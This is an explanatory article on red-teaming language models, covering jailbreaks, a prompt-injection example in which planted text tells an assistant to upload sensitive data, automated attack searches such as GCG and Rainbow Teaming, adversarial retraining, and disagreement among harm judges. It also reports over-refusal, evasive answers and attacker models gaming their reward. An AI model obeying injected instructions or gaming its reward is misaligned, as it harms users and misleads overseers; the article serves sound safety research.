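# Using red-teaming results to find and correct a language model's weak spots

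## What does red-teaming a language model produce?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to learn where it fails. A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and generates text in reply; many current models also read files, browse the web and operate other software. Red teams for these models often "search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour", according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They produce a set of records, each pairing an input with the bad response that one version of the model gave. Developers use the records to measure how often the model fails and as raw material for training it to fail less.

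### Attacker, target model and judge

The *target model* is the language model under test. The *attacker* is the person, program or other model that writes inputs meant to make the target model fail. The *judge* decides whether a response is a *failure*, meaning that it breaks a stated rule by being harmful or wrong.

People or software can fill the roles of attacker and judge. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) used software for both. A small language model wrote the prompts, a second model answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. An answer counted as a failure if that probability was above 0.5. In older studies, one person often both attacked the model and judged its answers, which is convenient but lets the attacker's pride in an attempt bias the verdict.

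A *jailbreak* is one of two kinds of attack that come up constantly. The user is the attacker and tries to get content that the model's training taught it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation of a plain harmful request. The attacker rewrites the request, for instance by adding a phrase or putting it into an unusual encoding, until the model complies.

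A *prompt injection* is text meant to override the model's legitimate instructions, often written by a third party. It may sit in an email, a web page, a code repository or the output of a tool. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a planted instruction tells the assistant to upload sensitive data to an outside server while it handles an ordinary request from the user. The judge therefore has to check how the model used its tools as well as what it wrote. A browser agent, which reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf, is an obvious target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the use of automated red-teaming to find and patch attacks on one.

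Some failures occur without any trick by the red-teamer. Red-teamers testing the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

Red-teaming results are usually summarized by the *attack success rate*, the fraction of attacks that produce a response the judge counts as a failure. Researchers also compute the rate over attack *goals*, counting a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and the attacker makes 20 attempts at every goal, the attack success rate is 10% by attempt but 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, by goal, for the same model and the same attacks.

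Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are flawed because the rates were not measured in comparable ways. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if they know the goals, the number of tries and the judge used to produce it.

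### One record, field by field

For example, a shop's written rule might allow refunds within 30 days, with a receipt. A red-teamer tries to get the shop's customer-service assistant to invent a more generous rule, and succeeds. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant promise a refund that the shop does not offer |
| Input | A customer writes that a member of staff already agreed to a 90-day refund without a receipt, and asks for the terms in writing |
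| Response | The assistant apologises for the confusion and sets out a 90-day, no-receipt policy, which does not exist |
| Verdict | Failure: the response contradicts the written refund rule |
| Severity | Medium: the customer is misled and the shop may lose money, but nobody is in danger |
| Model version | The assistant as deployed on 3 March, with that day's instructions |
| Notes | Fails in 4 of 10 repeats; in none of 10 when the customer leaves out the claim about staff |

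Red-teaming records vary in what they include. Ahmad and colleagues list the prompt and response (or the whole conversation), the category of the finding, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how the red-teamer chose that level.

Goal and input are separate fields because many different inputs can serve one goal, and an analyst will later want to group them. Reaching a verdict requires a rule. In the refund case the rule is written down, but in practice much of the work after a red-teaming campaign is deciding which findings an existing policy covers. Ahmad and colleagues write that when no policy covers a finding, the developer must decide whether to create one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. A severity rating helps the developer decide what to repair first.

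The model version is easy to leave out of a record, but developers often change models and the safeguards around them, so a finding from an early snapshot may describe a problem that no longer exists. The notes matter because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one bad answer could be chance. Four failures in ten attempts, falling to none when one detail is removed, hint at a *weak spot*, a describable group of inputs on which the model fails more often than elsewhere. Perhaps this assistant gives way whenever a customer cites an authority it cannot check, but one record cannot establish that.

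There is also something the record lacks, namely what the assistant should have written.

### How a record can teach a model

The most direct remedy is to train the model to *imitate* a good answer. Someone writes a reply in which the assistant states the 30-day rule and offers to pass the customer's claim to a colleague, and training makes the model more likely to give that reply to that input. Yun and colleagues automated the writing by instructing the target model to refuse each successful attack prompt, then trained it on the resulting pairs of prompt and refusal. In the shop example, a refusal would be a poor correction because the customer has asked a fair question.

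To give a *preference*, someone only has to mark the better of two responses to the same input. For example, a response that hedges about the 90-day policy is better than one that puts it in writing, and that judgement is usable even if no one has written an ideal reply. Enough of these judgements can be used to train a *preference model*, a second model that scores any response.

Training with *reward* uses only the input from the record. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the target model writes new answers to the input, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a preference model, a classifier or a simple check on whether the assistant quoted the right number of days. What the model learns depends on what the scorer rewards. A model rewarded only for resisting prompt injections could get the highest score by doing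 nothing. When OpenAI trained models to withstand these attacks, it rewarded them both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task.

### Build it, break it, fix it

Feeding attacks back into training is older than today's chatbots. Ruef and colleagues used the phrase "build it, break it, fix it" in 2016 for a contest in writing secure programs, and in 2017 Ettinger and colleagues had teams of researchers build and break language-processing systems. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a repeating procedure in which paid online workers tried to break a classifier for offensive language, not a chatbot.

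The researchers trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, added them to the training data, trained a new classifier and asked the workers to try to fool that one too. Training on inputs chosen or written to make a model fail is called *adversarial training*.

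Workers could score up to five points per session, one for each time they got past the system within two tries. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, because retraining had made the system harder to fool. From round two on, a message had to fool the original classifier as well as the newest one, but this rule doesn't explain the drop, since fewer than 1% of messages in those rounds got past the newest classifier but not the original.

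As a control, Dinan and colleagues also asked workers for 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and trained a classifier on those instead. These messages were blunter. 18.2% contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, where workers had turned to negation and insinuation. Training on them worked less well against the adversarial test messages, on which the control classifier reached an F1 score of 41.8 and the adversarially trained one reached 67.6. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were actually offensive.)

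On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the retrained classifier caught slightly more of the offensive ones than the original (86% against 82%), but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%. These false alarms resemble a later problem, *over-refusal*, in which a model turns down a legitimate request because it looks like a harmful one.

The repair also did not carry over to conversations. When the researchers let workers write their message as the next line of a conversation, the average score rose back to 2.89. A remark that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply, and the classifier had learned nothing about this from three rounds of single messages.

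### Attacking the chatbot itself

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) moved the attack from the classifier to the chatbot itself. Workers talked with a range of chatbots, tried to provoke unsafe replies, and labelled each reply as they went. Other workers checked the labels. The resulting dataset has 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and the bots produced a third of those.

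The researchers tried two fixes on their base chatbot. The first was a filter that used a classifier, trained partly on the new dialogues, to check both sides of the conversation. When the classifier found something unsafe, the filter replaced the chatbot's reply with a change of subject. The second fix changed the chatbot's training data. Wherever a classifier flagged an exchange in that data, the researchers replaced the original reply with a change of subject and trained the chatbot to imitate it.

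Human raters then judged the replies to 180 adversarial dialogues. The base chatbot was safe 55% of the time, the retrained one 78.3%, and the one behind the new filter 94.4%. The gap between the last two overstates the advantage of filtering, because the retrained chatbot had learned from a weaker classifier. With that weaker classifier as its filter, the base chatbot scored 83.9%. These figures come from a *static test*, which replays a fixed set of attacks. Xu and colleagues chose this so that differences in the workers' skill would not affect the comparison, but it also means that nobody in the test was trying to get around the retraining or the filters.

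### The Anthropic dataset

In a larger study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers and released 38,961 of their attacks. Each attack was an open-ended conversation, usually of one to four turns, with a model the workers could not identify.

The target models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and four types. The *plain* model had one sample conversation in its prompt to make it behave like an assistant. The *prompted* model had 14, all showing helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The *rejection sampling* system drew 16 responses from the prompted model and kept those that a preference model scored as least harmful. The fourth type was trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), using the preference model's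 score as the reward. The attacks were spread unevenly across these models.

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The number of conversations is large for the biggest prompted model because those conversations trained the preference model. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so the attack also produced preference data.

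The study's best-known result is that only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. This result is based on the preference model's harmlessness score for the worst reply in each conversation. Ganguli and colleagues also asked the workers to rate their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings show no clear trend with size for any type. The RLHF models were trained to maximise the harmlessness score, so some of their improvement may come from learning to score well rather than from becoming less harmful. But the workers' ratings are not very reliable either. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

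Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, though RLHF models matched them at the largest size. However, it seemed to the researchers that the rejection sampling models often stayed harmless by being evasive. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones, which surprised the researchers because the prompt had worked well in their earlier static tests. The fixed prompts in those tests were probably easier to withstand than attacks by a person who reads each reply and tries again. An *adaptive attack* is one that changes in response to the model or defence it faces.

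The dataset's makers acknowledge its limitations. Roughly 50 workers wrote about 80% of it, and a few of them filled in templates. It contains no attacks on the models' ability to write code. The released data also has no attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's staff found that these worked on the RLHF model.

Attacker models now do much of the work that crowdworkers did in 2022, but the order of the steps has changed little. An attacker tries many inputs on a known version of the target model, and a judge marks the failures. Analysts group the failures into weak spots and choose which to correct. A person or program supplies a better response, a preference or a reward, and the developer trains the model on it. The attacker then tests the retrained model with *held-out* attacks, which played no part in training or selection, and with new attacks designed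 for it. A separate check looks for legitimate requests that the model has started to refuse.

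## How do attack algorithms find failures?

A static test takes the least computing of any attack on a language model, because it needs only prompts that someone has already collected. Writing new attacks for one target takes much more computing, because the target model has to answer every attempt, but it can find failures that no stored prompt would trigger.

Stored attacks often fail because they were chosen for working on a different model. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) ran one search algorithm separately against several models, then replayed each model's attacks on the others. The prompts from the search against Mistral 7B, a small open model, worked on Mistral 96% of the time but on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time. Anyone who had only those prompts would have thought Llama 2 almost immune, yet the prompts from the search against Llama 2 itself worked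 on it 95% of the time. They also worked on Mistral 64% of the time. In general, attacks carried over better from safer models to less safe ones than the reverse.

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for a replayed set of attacks that disguise requests as coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on a DeepSeek chat model and 2% of the time on Llama3-70B. The low rate mostly shows that Llama3-70B resists this one disguise, since the model failed 81% of the time on a new set of prompts. Diao and colleagues had designed the new set to work across models by keeping only prompts that a scoring model expected to succeed on all of six smaller models. A stored dataset can therefore be made more general, but it becomes less useful after publication if developers train on it, deliberately or not.

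### The search objective

Most of the algorithms below maximise some version of the same quantity. Let x be a prompt, y the target model's response and R(y) the judge's score, which is higher for worse responses. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes x, and π₀(x) the probability that an ordinary language model would write it. The attacker's task is to

maximise E[ R(y) + λ·N(x) − β·log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ]

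where E is the average over the attacker's prompts and the target's responses. N(x) is a novelty score, which is high when x differs from earlier prompts. The last term is a penalty for unnatural text. An ordinary language model almost never writes gibberish, so an attacker that often writes it has a large ratio π(x)/π₀(x) and pays for it. (The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The weights λ and β set how much novelty and naturalness count. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, use nearly this formula, with an extra bonus for randomness.

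Yun and colleagues give an exact solution to the problem without the novelty term. The best attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to π₀(x)·exp(S(x)/β), where S(x) is the average score of the responses to x. Take two equally natural prompts with average scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The best attacker writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01. At the lower β, it almost never writes the second prompt, even though that prompt also nearly always gets a bad response.

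### From a list of questions to a trained attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of making an attacker. The attacker was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. The judge was a smaller classifier trained on the adversarial conversations Xu and colleagues published in 2021.

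The researchers began with *zero-shot* generation, which needs no examples or extra training. They gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, and 3.7% of them got an offensive reply, which gave the researchers more than 18,000 failures to build on.

For *few-shot* generation, they put five of these questions at the top of the list before Gopher wrote the next one. They picked the five at random but strongly favoured questions that had already provoked an offensive reply. For *supervised learning*, they trained Gopher on the successful zero-shot questions so that it would write similar ones without being shown examples. They made only one pass through the data to keep Gopher's questions from becoming too alike.

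Finally, they trained the supervised attacker further with *reinforcement learning*, using the classifier's score for the chatbot's reply as the reward. A penalty like the β term kept the attacker close to its starting point. The researchers tried three penalty strengths.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
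| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (Xu and colleagues' data) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a higher number means more repetition. Each step down the list of automated methods raised the success rate and reduced the variety. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attack had found a real weak spot, because the chatbot tends to say something objectionable when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, but a developer does not need so many similar examples.

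Perez and colleagues also tried few-shot generation with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, choosing its examples almost entirely from the most successful questions. This attacker got offensive replies 13.4% of the time, about as often as reinforcement learning with the strong penalty, and its questions were much more varied (Self-BLEU 33.7). However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the attacker trained with reinforcement learning, and an offensive reply is less surprising when the question was offensive too.

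The same approach can look for other kinds of failure if the opening list and the judge change. In one test, the researchers had Gopher list questions that ask for a phone number, and the judge was a short program that recognised the format of one. Of the chatbot's 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number. Some were real numbers for helplines, hospitals or private individuals, which the chatbot sometimes gave as its own.

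### Why a rewarded attacker repeats itself

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning learns only from prompts that it has written. Suppose it writes a question about invisibility early on and gets a high score. Training makes such questions more likely, so the attacker writes more of them, and they score well again. Other tricks might work equally well, but the attacker tries them less and less often, so they have little chance to be rewarded. The judge's score also does not fall when the attacker repeats a trick.

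A stronger naturalness penalty slows this down, but it also keeps the attacker close to an ordinary language model, which may not be good at attacking. When Hong and colleagues raised β, the prompts became more varied but less effective. Making the attacker choose its words more randomly also increased variety, but much less than rewarding novelty did.

### Curiosity rewards

Hong and colleagues based the novelty term on an idea from research on robots and game-playing programs, where a *curiosity* reward encourages the learner to reach situations it has not seen before. They compared each new prompt with all the prompts the attacker had written during training, both by counting shared word sequences and by using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. The more a prompt resembled earlier ones, the less reward it received, so the reward for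 a trick shrank as the attacker repeated it.

The attacker was GPT-2, a very small model with 137 million parameters. In one test, it added a few words to the start of a film review and tried to make another copy of GPT-2 continue it with toxic text. Curiosity made the attacks more varied without making them less successful. In tests against two models trained to follow instructions, curiosity increased both variety and success. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective prompts were harder to find in these tests, so exploring helped.

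They also attacked Llama 2-chat 7B, which had produced no toxic responses to an earlier fixed set of prompts, and reported 196 prompts that worked. Judge errors probably inflate that number. One of the example replies they print tells the user that they are a language model and so cannot become a doctor. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic, though it is only confused.

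A novelty reward can also fail if it measures difference poorly. Yun and colleagues found that attackers could score well on embedding distance while staying within a few categories of harm. They tested attackers trained with curiosity rewards and others trained as *generative flow networks*, which aim to sample many good answers in proportion to their reward instead of settling on the best one. One such attacker kept finding new ways to ask for a stranger's home address. The researchers therefore measured variety by harm category as well. To address the problem, they repaired the target model during the search so that old attacks stopped earning rewards.

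### A grid of attack types

Rainbow Teaming, a method from Samvelyan and colleagues, keeps its attacks in a grid of categories fixed in advance. The ten rows are kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and the ten columns are styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. A new prompt can only replace one in the same cell, so a successful prompt about fraud cannot push out a weaker one about self-harm.

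In each round, the algorithm picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit that cell's kind of harm and once to fit its style. If the result is too close to the original, the algorithm throws it away. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the algorithm keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

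Samvelyan and colleagues found that the search did better when it adapted prompts from one cell to another than when it rewrote them only within their own cell or wrote each one from scratch. A trick that works for one kind of crime often needs only a small change to work for another, so a success in one cell helps to fill its neighbours.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B. These figures are not comparable with the 42.3% that Perez and colleagues reported, because the grid holds only the 100 prompts that survived selection, whereas Perez and colleagues sampled freely from the trained attacker.

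The similarity check makes the prompts more varied but lowers the success rate. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, and Self-BLEU (here on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search had started to copy its best prompts into many cells with only small changes.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used a grid to look for wrong answers. They sorted trivia questions by topic, length and question word (who, when, where and so on), and a judge compared Llama 2-chat 7B's answers with those of the larger 70B version. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the algorithm wrote every question from scratch. The larger model can be wrong too, so a disagreement needs to be checked before it is counted as the smaller model's failure.

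A later version, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps all the prompts in a cell that score above a threshold, instead of only the best one. This saves useful attacks that the original algorithm would discard. Both versions can only fill cells that someone defined in advance.

### Automatically generated goals

Another way to force variety is to give the attacker many different goals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a method by Beutel and colleagues in which a capable language model first generates specific goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car. A second model is then trained with reinforcement learning to achieve whichever goal it receives.

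The attacker's reward has three parts: a general score from a moderation model, a rule-based score for the specific goal, and a bonus for differing from past attempts. Without the rule-based score, the attacker could earn its reward with any harmful response, so it could ignore the assigned goal and use the same attack every time. With it, if the goal is to get advice on stealing a car, a rude reply doesn't earn the full reward.

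The bonus for difference then encourages the attacker to vary its tactics as well as its goals. This matters because, according to OpenAI, automated attackers tend to either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

### Search guided by gradients

All the methods so far only send text to the target model and read its replies. Gradient-guided search also uses the model's internal parameters. The best-known version, GCG, published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, adds a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request and changes the string until the model becomes likely to start complying.

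The algorithm computes a *gradient* to narrow its search, because trying every possible string would take far too long. The gradient estimates how much a small change in the input would raise or lower the chance that the model complies. The algorithm uses these estimates to shortlist replacement tokens, tests those on the model, keeps the best and repeats. The attacker needs access to the model's parameters during the search, but Yun and colleagues note that the resulting strings can also work on other models.

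The basic method doesn't require the text to be natural, so the result may be meaningless to a human reader, which limits the method's use for repair. Perez and colleagues argue that such attacks tend to look arbitrary, while questions written by a language model can reveal systematic problems. Unnatural text is also easier for a filter to detect, and later methods have searched for strings that read more like ordinary language.

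### Success rate and the number of distinct failures

An attacker can have a high success rate while using only a few kinds of attack. Suppose two attackers each try 100 times to get a shop's assistant to promise a refund that the shop's rules forbid. An analyst then sorts the assistant's failures by the trick that caused them.

| Trick | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a member of staff agreed | 57 | 9 |
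| Cites an earlier email from the shop | 3 | 5 |
| Says that the receipt burned in a house fire | 0 | 4 |
| Quotes another shop's policy as this one's | 0 | 3 |
| Asks for the refund terms in another language | 0 | 2 |
| Asks for help to "correct" the policy page | 0 | 1 |
| **Failures in 100 attempts** | **60** | **24** |
| **Distinct tricks** | **2** | **6** |

Attacker A has a higher success rate, 60% compared with B's 24%. But if the developer repaired everything A found, four of the tricks B found would still work on the assistant. A is better for estimating how much damage a determined customer with one good trick could do, and B is better for deciding what to repair.

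Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, found the same pattern in real attacks. Their method draws on a public library of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet. An older method, WildTeaming, picks a request and some tactics at random and tells an attacker model to combine them. Pairing one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations, so most will never be tried. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with one that learns.

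They used a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with many machines has to divide the coins between those that have paid well and those that are still mostly untried. A contextual bandit also sees a description of each machine, so that a win on one says something about similar ones. Here the machines are combinations of requests and tactics, and the descriptions are embeddings. One trial works like this:

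1. The algorithm draws 500 combinations at random from the library.
2. A small neural network estimates how likely each one is to succeed, and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. The algorithm draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a wider curve where the uncertainty is greater. It chooses the highest score, so a combination that it knows little about sometimes wins.
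4. The attacker model writes an attack from the chosen combination, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the attack worked.
5. The network learns from the verdict. A combination that worked is not allowed again.

The network is tiny, with 2,201 parameters in the version that uses one tactic at a time. One setting controls how much it explores. Zymet and colleagues compared WildTeaming's random choice with a "subtle" version, which explores more, and an "aggressive" version, which exploits what has worked. Each of the three methods made 10,000 attempts against each target.

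| Target and method | Success rate | Distinct requests that worked | Distinct tactics that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 2,293 |
| Mistral-7B, subtle | 36.3% | 3,021 | 2,904 |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 56.7% | 2,613 | 4,068 |
| Llama-3-70B, random | 8.8% | 864 | 876 |
| Llama-3-70B, subtle | 15.5% | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 45.0% | 1,052 | 2,933 |

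On both targets, the subtle version succeeded less often than the aggressive one but got harmful answers to more of the requests. The aggressive version succeeded with more tactics. Which attacker found "more distinct failures" therefore depends on whether the developer counts the requests the model helped with or the tactics that persuaded it. Different library entries can also be near-duplicates, so none of these counts gives the number of weak spots.

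The trained network also transferred between models better than many fixed prompts do. The aggressive version, trained only on Mistral-7B, had a 25.4% success rate on Llama-3-70B. That was well below the 45.0% it reached when trained on Llama-3-70B, but almost three times the rate of random choice.

Zymet and colleagues also tested the method on HarmBench, a public set of harmful goals. It achieved 100% of the goals on Mistral-7B and 93.4% on Llama-3-70B, compared with 64.5% and 23.8% for a version of GCG. These rates count goals achieved, with up to 150 attempts at each, so they are not comparable with the rates in the table, which count successful attempts. The figures for GCG and the other competing methods came from an earlier paper, not from new runs. The bandit's main limitation is that it only selects tactics from its library, while some competing methods can generate new ones.

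### An attacker for goals it has not seen

Most of these attack algorithms search for harmful content, because good classifiers for it exist. Developers also worry about failures that such classifiers rarely cover, such as code that tries to install a nonexistent software package. This code is wrong, and it becomes dangerous if someone publishes malware under the invented name.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) describes an attacker trained to work from a short description of any goal. A large language model first turns the description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions to check whether an attack succeeded. The attacker, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, receives the goal with one example and one disguise and writes an attack. During training, another language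 model uses the five questions to judge the target's response. A successful attack earns 1 point, an unsuccessful one 0, and an answer in the wrong format −0.2.

Training covered goals such as insults, threats and Windows product keys. On new attack instructions for these goals, the trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B before training. The judge in this test used the same kind of questions that determined the reward during training, so some of the gain may come from the attacker learning to satisfy those questions.

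The researchers had held out other goals, including malware and invented software packages, and tested these with separate programs that search responses for specific patterns. The success rate improved less on these goals, from 21% to 29%. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target model, reached 38%, although it had not done best in validation tests on familiar goals. Some of the held-out goals had a success rate of zero before and after training because the generated examples had drifted away from the patterns the programs detect.

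Early experiments with a single goal showed that an attacker can earn the reward without causing a real failure. When the goal was malware, the detection program checked only whether the response contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script with some security purpose and received full reward for harmless code. Padmakumar and colleagues saw little of this once they trained on many goals with specific questions for each.

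The trained attackers' successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model's, even though every attacker received a wide range of examples and disguises. The researchers then added a reward for differing from a reference set of attacks. In one set-up, this made successful attacks more varied and raised the success rate on unseen goals, but slightly lowered it on goals used in training. When they added the reward to the set-up that had worked best without it, training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the goals it had trained on.

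## How is a response judged to be a failure?

Attack algorithms search for whatever the judge scores highly, so the failures they find depend on what the judge checks for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, and adds that the story is false. A judge that checks for compliance may count this as a failure because the model has arguably done what the user asked, while a judge that checks for harmful consequences may not, since nobody is likely to believe the headline.

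### People, classifiers and language models

People can apply a written policy and take context into account, but they are slow and often disagree. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, pairs of raters labelled 525 responses as harmful or safe and disagreed on 27% of them. Of the responses they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. After another rater settled the disputes, 23.6% of all the responses were labelled harmful, so a study that discards disputed responses can miss many failures.

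Agreement also depends on which model people are judging. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses on a five-point scale of harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.82 for GPT-4o but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. They disagreed most often about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless answer.

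The simplest automated judge searches a response for refusal phrases and counts it as a failure if it finds none. One widely used list has 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not", so a program using it would count harmful instructions that contain "never" as a refusal.

A trained classifier such as Llama Guard learns from labelled examples. It takes little compute to run, but it may miss kinds of harm that its training labels left out. A language-model judge follows written instructions, so a developer can change the rule without training a new judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of jailbreaks that take several turns, compared both types with human labels. Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. A GPT judge flagged far fewer, but its verdicts matched the human labels less often overall.

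Automated judges also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of responses, even when both models came from the same family. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on a scale like the one above, although the judges' averages over many responses showed similar trends. A developer can therefore trust a judge's averages more than its verdict on a single response, but repairing the model depends on those single verdicts.

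### Yes-or-no verdicts and scales

A yes-or-no verdict gives a mild insult and working instructions for a weapon the same label. A scale separates them, but judges agree less about exact levels. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a language-model judge with native speakers of several languages and found more agreement on whether a response was safe or unsafe than on its rating on a five-point scale. This is partly because ratings of 4 and 5 differ on the scale but both mean "unsafe". In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements between human raters were between neighbouring levels.

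When responses are scored on a scale, someone has to choose which scores count as failures. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same scores from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or higher as successful attacks gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. With a judge that scored from 0 to 10, the cutoff hardly mattered because most scores were at one end or the other.

### Eight judges on the same responses

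Researchers often take their definition of harm from somewhere else. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only five developed their own definition. In 23 papers the definition came from earlier work, in 18 the researchers left it to the judge model, and 23 gave none. (Some papers fall into more than one group.)

To test how much this matters, Wan and colleagues used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, to attack two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used GCG, the gradient-guided search, and a method that disables refusal inside the model. Eight judges assessed the same 2,080 responses.

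One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to GCG, using a rule fixed in advance. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response that gave steps towards the goal counted as a failure even if the steps would not work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news, a response counted only if the text could cause harm. When a model agreed to help build a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce, the response did not count as a failure. Under this rule, 48 responses were failures.

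| Judge | Responses flagged | Failures among them | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68 | 41 (60%) | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 (69%) | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 (82%) | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 (22%) | 35 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 48 | 32 (67%) | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 38 (76%) | 10 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 65 | 41 (63%) | 7 |
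| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 39 (83%) | 9 |

The eight judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but they disagreed on most of the failures (39 of 48).

The choice of judge could also reverse the comparison between the models. The attack worked about equally well on Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%) according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, largely because it missed 14 of Llama-3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation. The difference between these two rates was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. It reads the response without the request, and flagged many of Llama-3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

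Large differences remained when the judge changed. With all eight judges, disabling refusal outperformed GCG by 58 to 91 percentage points.

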